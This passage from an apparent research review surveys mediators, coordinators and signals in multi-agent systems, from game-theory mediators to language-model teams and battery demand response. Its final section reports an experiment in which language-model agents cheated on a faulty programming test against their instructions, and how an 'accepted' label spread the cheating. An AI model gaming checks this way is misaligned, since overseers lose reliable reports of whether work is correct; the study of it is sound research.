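| Ten rounds, 10 agents, delegate round by round | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Ten rounds, 10 agents, delegate once for all ten | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

In the one-round game with three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time when two agents had delegated, close to the calculated 75%. The naive mediator failed almost completely in the larger one-round games, where contributing is worthwhile only if at least six agents do it. On average, only about two of the 10 agents, or three of the 25, delegated to the naive mediator, while more than 90% delegated to the constrained one.

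These are small games in which the best joint action is obvious. Ivanov and colleagues chose them to isolate the problem of getting agents to take part, and left harder environments to later work.

### Language models that design their own mediator

Tewolde and colleagues let the agents propose the mediator. Each language model designed a plan specifying an action for every possible number of delegators. The models then voted on the proposals and decided separately whether to delegate to the winner. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

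The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three agents could contribute to a common fund. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5, and each could gain by undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more with another, who decided whether to share the returns.

The researchers compared mediation with three other mechanisms:

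- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember earlier rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change each round, but players see a record of a new partner's past actions. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to one another for particular actions. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

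| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
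| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, often cooperated, doing so about half the time in most of the games.

The last column shows the effect of selection for high payoffs. The researchers started with equal numbers of each model and simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common. This eliminated the little cooperation that existed without a mechanism, but led to full cooperation under mediation. The mediation score rose because models that delegated unreliably earned less and became rare, not because any model learned. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 under mediation. It sometimes concluded that delegating was its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

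#### How many agents have to opt in

Mediation and contracts depend on players opting in, whereas repetition and reputation affect every player automatically. In the study's public goods game, the fund multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them among three players. If only two contribute, each contributor ends up with 1, the same as if nobody had contributed. A mediator can therefore make delegating players better off than under universal defection only if all three delegate. If each player independently delegated four times out of five, all three would delegate in 51% of rounds, compared with 64% for both players in a two-player game.

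This game accounts for almost all of the difference between mediation and contracts. Contracts also need everyone's signature, but the models signed more reliably than they delegated. The mediators' wording also mattered. Under the models' proposals, delegating was an equilibrium 80–89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but less often in the other two games.

In theory, mediation could have reached a score of 1 in every game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. If everyone delegates, the mediator chooses the actions that produce the better outcome. Otherwise, it plays the delegating players' actions from the original equilibrium. However, universal defection also remains an equilibrium, as in the two-agent example.

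### A similarity score with no mediator

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that leaves agents even freer. For example, they told a language model that the other agent's decision-making was 70% similar to its own, and that the other agent had the same information. Payoffs stayed the same, nobody acted on the model's behalf, and it could ignore the similarity score without penalty. The study covered nine models and five games, with scores from 0% to 100% and ten answers per setting.

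On the usual analysis, the score should make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting still yields more. It can matter to an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, as evidential decision theory does. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating yields 2*s* on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating looks better when *s* is above 50%. Causal decision theory rejects this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

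Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. When the researchers raised the payoff from mutual cooperation to 5, which lowers the calculated threshold to 20%, three of the responsive models switched at scores of 10% to 30%.

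The effect was much weaker with three players. In the public goods game, only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60%. The calculated threshold in that game is still 50%, so the payoffs don't explain the decline. Rewording the prompt also reduced cooperation in some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating when the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar.

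#### Where the score comes from

To measure similarity in practice, Kundu and colleagues compared models' answers on existing tests and gave the resulting scores to the players. Players in the prisoner's dilemma achieved 73% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores were based on moral questions, but 2% when they were based on a very difficult knowledge exam, on which the models often gave different answers.

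In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation achieved 83%, more than any version of Kundu and colleagues' similarity score, although the two studies tested different models. Kundu and colleagues rank the better versions of their score above mediation, but that ranking compares their results in the prisoner's dilemma with mediation's average across four games.

Gemini and Claude also cooperated in response to scores that supposedly came from dice rolls or coin tosses. A model that cooperates for this reason gets 0 if its partner defects. A mediator with the plan in the first example would have defected on the model's behalf.

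### What the right to refuse protects and costs

The right to refuse protects agents from a coordinator that misjudges what they want. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with simulated diners who book tables through a platform. Each diner names a restaurant and says whether the platform may change the booking. The platform then looks for the best total outcome for the diners who allowed changes, without making any of them worse off than under the bookings they named.

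When the platform knew the diners' tastes, letting them choose whether to delegate worked nearly as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. When tastes depended mostly on things the platform couldn't see, it did much better than the planner, which often sent people to restaurants they didn't want. The platform's promise to leave nobody worse off didn't protect diners, because it relied on the same mistaken estimates of their tastes, but they protected themselves by declining to delegate.

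Refusal also protects an agent from being sacrificed for a higher total payoff, but this can lower social welfare. Ivanov and colleagues modify a prisoner's dilemma by giving agent B a third action, self-sacrifice, which gives A 5 and B nothing. This is the highest total in the game, so a naive mediator chooses it. B therefore refuses to delegate and defects, which secures it at least 1, and both agents end up with 1.

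The best plan that B will accept mixes mutual cooperation and sacrifice equally.

| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B sacrifices itself | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal mix of cooperation and sacrifice | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The right to refuse therefore lowers the pair's total by 0.5, a tenth of the maximum, and keeps B from ending up with nothing. All the gains still go to A in this plan. The trained mediator gave B slightly more, cooperating about 60% of the time, and the total came to about 4.35.

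When all agents are in the same position, letting them refuse the mediator need not lower the total outcome. Ivanov and colleagues cite a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that some mediator can always sustain the best total outcome in such symmetric games. Learning that plan may still be harder when agents can leave at any time. In the ten-round game with three agents, both mediators did far better when agents had to decide once for the whole game. The naive mediator then did almost as well as the constrained one, so limiting exit achieved most of what the constraints were meant to achieve.

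### When refusing is free only in name

The participation constraints compare an agent's payoff from delegating with its payoff from refusing while the same mediator is present. A mediator can meet them by raising the payoff from delegating or by lowering the payoff from refusing. So an agent that is free to refuse may still be worse off than it would be without the mediator.

McAleer and colleagues call the harshest version a Punishing Mediator. If everyone delegates, it chooses the outcome with the highest total payoff. If anyone refuses, it uses the agents that delegated to minimize the refusers' payoffs. Suppose ten diners choose among five restaurants with two seats each, and a meal is worth 1. If one diner refuses to delegate, the mediator sends the other nine to the refuser's restaurant. Each of the ten then has a one in five chance of a seat, and so an expected payoff of 0.2.

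In the prisoner's dilemma, this mediator behaves exactly like the one in the first example. Defecting for a lone delegator protects that agent and also gives the refuser the lowest possible payoff. But a refuser who defects still gets 1, as it would have without a mediator, so it loses only the chance of a higher payoff. The diner, by contrast, loses something it could have had without a mediator.

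Punishment can also discourage learners from delegating. If ten agents each try delegating half the time, all ten delegate together in only about one round in a thousand, and in the other rounds the mediator is punishing someone. In simulations with random games, few agents delegated to the Punishing Mediator when there were many actions to choose from. McAleer and colleagues also tested both mediators in a game where two agents collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. The agents always learned to delegate to the mediator that left no delegator worse off, but never to the punishing one. When one agent tried delegating to the punishing mediator, the other agent usually had not, and both earned little.

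Ivanov and colleagues say that their method doesn't punish outsiders, and by the same test, the constrained mediator in the three-agent common-fund game doesn't. An agent that stays out can expect to gain 1, which is less than the 4/3 it would gain with a naive mediator but more than the zero it would gain with none. However, neither constraint refers to what agents would get without a mediator, so the method doesn't rule out harsher treatment in other games.

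The game of Chicken shows why the treatment of refusers matters even if nobody refuses. Suppose a mediator yields for both drivers when both delegate, so each gets 6. If it also always yielded for a lone delegator, the other driver could get 7 by refusing to delegate and then going. The mediator can remove this gain by going for a lone delegator just one time in seven, which lowers a refuser's best payoff to 6. If it went every time, a refuser would get at most 2.

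Under both plans, the two drivers delegate and get 6 each. But under the harsher plan, the mediator could instead always send A first and make B yield when both delegate. B would then get 2 and still gain nothing by leaving, although drivers without a mediator average about 4.67 in the equilibrium where both randomise. If the mediator did this under the milder plan, B could leave and get 6. An agent's payoff from refusing therefore limits how badly a mediator can treat it and how large a fee the mediator could charge.

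## Wrong signals, self-interested coordinators and synchronised agents

The right to refuse protects an agent only if the agent can tell that a coordinator is bad for it, which may be hard to see from one agent's position. An accurate signal can do harm because every agent reacts to it in the same way, as when news of an extra road slows down all the drivers. A coordinator may also slant its advice towards its own goals, or steer agents to an equilibrium that suits only itself. It may also be wrong, and its mistake can then reach every agent at once.

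### One price for every household

Suppose 100 car chargers can each run in either of two hours, and every day a utility announces which hour was cheaper the day before. If all 100 move to that hour, it becomes the crowded one, and the next day they all move back. Even though every announcement is accurate, the load in each hour swings between 0 and 100 chargers, when 50 in each would be best.

Utilities risk the same effect when they vary the price of electricity through the day to shift customers' use to hours when power is plentiful. *Implementing Flexible Demand* (2017) gives the example of dishwashers that minimise their owners' bills under the same hourly tariff. They would very likely all start in the same second of the cheap hour.

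Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, simulated many households that each have a battery. A controller compares the current electricity price with a price limit, which falls as the battery fills. In one example, the limit is 40 cents per kilowatt-hour when the battery is empty and 20 cents when it is full. If the price is within the limit, the household charges its battery at the maximum rate. Otherwise it runs on stored power.

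Each household gains from this, and with a large battery of 40 kilowatt-hours it can cut its average electricity cost by more than a factor of four. But because the households all see the same price, their loads rise and fall together. Without batteries, individual ups and downs average out, so total demand in the simulations stayed near 0.5 kilowatts per household and never reached twice the average. With batteries that charge at 2 kilowatts, demand can jump to about 2.5 kilowatts per household, five times the average, and such peaks are not rare.

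The worst peak in demand comes after a long period of high prices, when all the batteries are empty and every household starts charging as soon as the price drops. The price may still be fairly high, so demand can peak while power is scarce.

Prices in this model vary at random and don't respond to demand. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017) adds a market in which 1,000 simulated temperature-controlled appliances bid for power every five minutes. After a coordinator broadcast sharp changes in the base price, the appliances' temperature cycles synchronised and demand oscillated, even though each appliance had its own bid curve. Some variety among the agents therefore doesn't always prevent synchronisation.

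### Breaking up the response

The example of the 100 chargers shows how several remedies could work, though Han and colleagues don't test any. The utility could send different signals, telling 50 chargers to use the first hour and 50 to use the second. This gives the ideal split but requires a separate message to each charger. Alternatively, each charger could flip a coin to choose its hour. Each hour would then have between 40 and 60 chargers on about 96% of days.

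A third option is to slow the response. If each charger in the crowded hour has only a 10% chance of moving, the average load there falls from 100 to 90, then 81, and comes close to 50 within a week. After that it stays within a few chargers of an even split, apart from random variation. Tolls that change slowly prevent swings among drivers for the same reason.

A household may not want to delay charging at random. In Han and colleagues' model, a low price tends to rise again, so a household that delays will usually pay more, while everyone benefits from the smaller peak. The coordinator would have to pay households to delay or build the delay into the devices.

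A limit on charging speed may be easier to accept. Savings levelled off once a battery could charge at about a fifth of its capacity per hour, which is 2 kilowatts for a 10 kilowatt-hour battery. Letting it charge at 5 kilowatts would save the household little more but raise the possible peak from 2.5 to 5.5 kilowatts. Slower price changes also reduced the peaks in the simulations, but households paid more because their batteries ran out during long expensive periods.

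### A sender with interests of its own

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, a sender and a receiver learn together on a ten-by-ten grid with apples and diamonds. The receiver moves and wants only apples. It can see either about a tenth of the grid or about half. The sender sees the whole grid but can't move. Before each episode, the sender commits to a probability *p* of recommending the receiver's best move. Otherwise, it recommends the move that is best for itself.

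If the receiver must either follow all the advice or none of it, it should follow only if *p* is at least:

$$p_{\min} = \frac{U_0 - V_{\text{biased}}}{V_{\text{honest}} - V_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $U_0$ is what the receiver earns alone, and the other two terms are what it earns by following fully honest or fully self-serving advice. When the sender wants only diamonds, the receiver earns about 54 from honest advice and about −6 from self-serving advice. A receiver with a wide view earns 12 alone, so the sender has to be honest at least 30% of the time. A receiver with a narrow view earns −21 alone, so even self-serving advice helps it, and the sender never has to be honest.

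The table shows average rewards after training, with the receiver's first in each pair. "Mostly diamonds" means the sender gets 0.5 for an apple and 0.87 for a diamond.

| What the sender wants | Receiver's view | Receiver alone | Free advice | Paid advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Narrow | −21 | 54, 54 | 6, 78 |
| Apples | Wide | 12 | 54, 54 | 20, 81 |
| Mostly diamonds | Narrow | −21 | 11, 49 | 4, 50 |
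| Mostly diamonds | Wide | 12 | 43, 18 | 24, 34 |
| Only diamonds | Narrow | −21 | −6, 48 | −3, 35 |
| Only diamonds | Wide | 12 | 35, −3 | 20, 6 |
| As few apples as possible | Narrow | −21 | −6, −35 | −8, −34 |
| As few apples as possible | Wide | 12 | 32, −75 | 11, −55 |

Receivers learned to discount free advice when they could see enough for themselves. When the sender wanted only diamonds, a receiver with a wide view collected 57 apples and 18 diamonds per episode, while one with a narrow view collected 15 apples and 69 diamonds. The wide-view receiver also earned far more than the 12 it would get under the formula, probably because it could decide at each move whether to follow the advice.

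#### Paying for honesty

With paid advice, the sender proposes *p* and the share of the receiver's reward it will take. The receiver can accept the offer, or reject it and go without advice for the episode. A large enough share gives the sender a reason to be honest. If honest advice lowers the sender's own reward by 20 and raises the receiver's by 50, the sender prefers honesty once its share exceeds 20/50, or 40%.

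This can't work for the professor who recommends weak students. Compared with recommending everyone, honest letters lower the professor's payoff by 2/3 per student and raise the recruiter's by 2/3, so the professor would need the recruiter's entire payoff to make up the loss.

On the grid, payment made advice more honest when the two agents' interests overlapped. With a sender that wanted mostly diamonds and a receiver with a narrow view, apples rose from 31 to 46 per episode and diamonds halved. But the receiver's reward fell from 11 to 4, because the sender learned to ask for at least 80% of it. Senders whose interests opposed the receiver's went back to giving self-serving advice and charged nothing, since the receiver had learned that the advice was worthless.

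The receiver earned less with paid advice than with free advice in all but one row of the table. The combined reward was lower in every row, though sometimes only slightly. A payment moves reward from one agent to the other without changing the total, so the receiver must have collected less of what the pair valued. This may be partly because the receiver got no advice when an offer was rejected.

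Receivers kept more when they could manage better alone. In another version, the receiver searched the grid systematically when it couldn't see an apple. With a narrow view and a sender that shared its interests, this receiver earned 25 under a contract instead of 6. Receivers couldn't bargain or turn to a rival sender, so these results are probably close to the worst case for a buyer of advice.

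### A coordinator that charges an entrance fee

A fee does less harm when the coordinator can earn it only by improving the agents' decisions. *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator* (Wei and Anastasopoulos, 2023) studies agents who arrive one at a time and decide whether, for example, a new product is good. Each agent gets a private hint and sees what earlier agents chose.

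Suppose each hint is right 63% of the time. Once one choice leads by two, the next agent does best to copy it, even if its own hint favours the other choice. Copying reveals nothing about that agent's hint, so everyone afterwards copies too. Economists call this an information cascade. About a quarter of these cascades settle on the wrong answer.

Wei and Anastasopoulos add a coordinator. An agent that joins privately reports its hint and receives a recommendation. Until a cascade would start, the coordinator charges nothing and recommends that agents follow their own hints. After that, it charges a fee and recommends whichever answer has more support among all the hints reported so far. On a tie, it repeats its last recommendation. Because the coordinator keeps counting new hints, a wrong cascade can end. With 101 honest reports, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

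The coordinator charges each agent exactly what that agent expects to gain by joining. The agents as a group still benefit, because better choices by earlier agents also help anyone who refuses to join. At 63% accuracy, the coordinator raises social welfare by 7.60%, of which the agents keep 7.02 percentage points and the coordinator gets 0.58. The calculation gives each agent 10% less weight than the one before, so it mostly reflects early agents, for whom the coordinator has few reports. The improvement is smaller when hints are nearly perfect or nearly useless.

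Unlike the sender on the grid, this coordinator has no stake in what the agents choose. It commits to its rule in advance, and agents that join face a large penalty for disobeying. Wei and Anastasopoulos suggest that a government or other neutral party could design the rule and hire a company to run it. A company that designed its own rule to maximise profit might choose a different one, and the proof that agents gain wouldn't cover that rule.

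### Central and decentralised teams of language models

A coordinator meant to help its team can still make mistakes or hinder the other members. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of language models with single models in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same computing budget for each. In a central team, one model divides up the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, members discuss the task with one another. In an independent team, members work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. The models didn't learn from payoffs during the tests, so the results concern how work is divided and how errors spread.

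The table shows how each type of team changed the success rate relative to a single model.

| Task | Single model's success rate | Central | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

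The type of task mattered much more than whether the team had a central coordinator. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one model can read company filings while another follows the news. Many of the Minecraft tasks take only a few steps, and each step depends on the one before. Teams with a central coordinator divided them anyway, assigning one model to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every model could already see. Their messages used up budget that a single model would have spent on the task. On command-line tasks, central coordination lowered success by 19%.

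Teams tended not to help once a single model succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones probably exceed that rate on more tasks. In centrally coordinated teams, capable workers also mattered more than a capable coordinator.

#### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 4.4 in central teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams and 17.2 in independent teams. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused during a run, not how often teams failed. Teams failed at whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single models. The factor didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

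Central checking reduced some kinds of mistake. Models overlooked information they already had at a rate of 8.3% in central teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. But central teams still had a lower average success rate than decentralised teams, at 46% compared with 48%.

The case for central assignment is stronger when agents can interfere with one another's work. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five models 20 linked programming jobs. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as a single model. Teams that chose their own jobs were slower than a single model, at 0.88 times its speed. Their members overwrote one another's files and started jobs before the necessary code existed, and the median number of failed tests was 19 instead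 of 4.

Fixed assignments also made agents wait longer for the slowest member, typically 2.6 seconds per round compared with 1.4, because no other agent could take over its work. The researchers knew which jobs depended on which, so the experiment shows the value of a well-informed coordinator but not the damage a mistaken one could do.

### When the centre is wrong

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) replaced some agents' answers with biased ones in teams predicting outcomes such as whether a person would reoffend. In star-shaped networks, where the other agents connect only through a central one, a biased answer changed more decisions when it came from the centre than from the edge. Teams in which agents had many direct connections changed their decisions less than teams that passed answers along a chain. Some language models adopted the bias, some changed their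 answers in no clear direction, and some moved away from the bias.

Lost or faulty messages expose the same weakness. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), communication faults ruined about 97% of otherwise successful runs in hierarchical teams, compared with 37% to 62% in flat teams. Hierarchical teams had only one route for the evidence, so a lost message cut it off, while flat teams could still use another route.

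Discussion can also correct errors that a central decision-maker would miss. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) compares agents that each see part of a situation with one agent that receives all their observations. With two of the models, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, the central agent did worse on a task-allocation problem despite having more information. Discussion seems to have given the agents a chance to reconsider. A team can therefore protect itself against a mistaken coordinator by keeping direct links between its members, though this requires more messages.

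### A check that approves cheating

Even an automatic check can act as a signal to a whole team if everyone sees its results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and agents could report the fault instead. A shared record showed teammates' code and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so the label went to code that cheated rather than to honest work.

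Announcing the acceptance rule was enough to increase cheating. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no one else cheat. Without the announcement, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

A verdict on one agent's work also affected its teammates. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents cheated too. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the decision lowered this to 68%. The verdict explains only part of the effect, because the record also showed agents a method that worked. Without the verdict labels, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 with them. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

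Warnings worked much better if they came before the earlier cheat was labelled as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and the effect did not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then.
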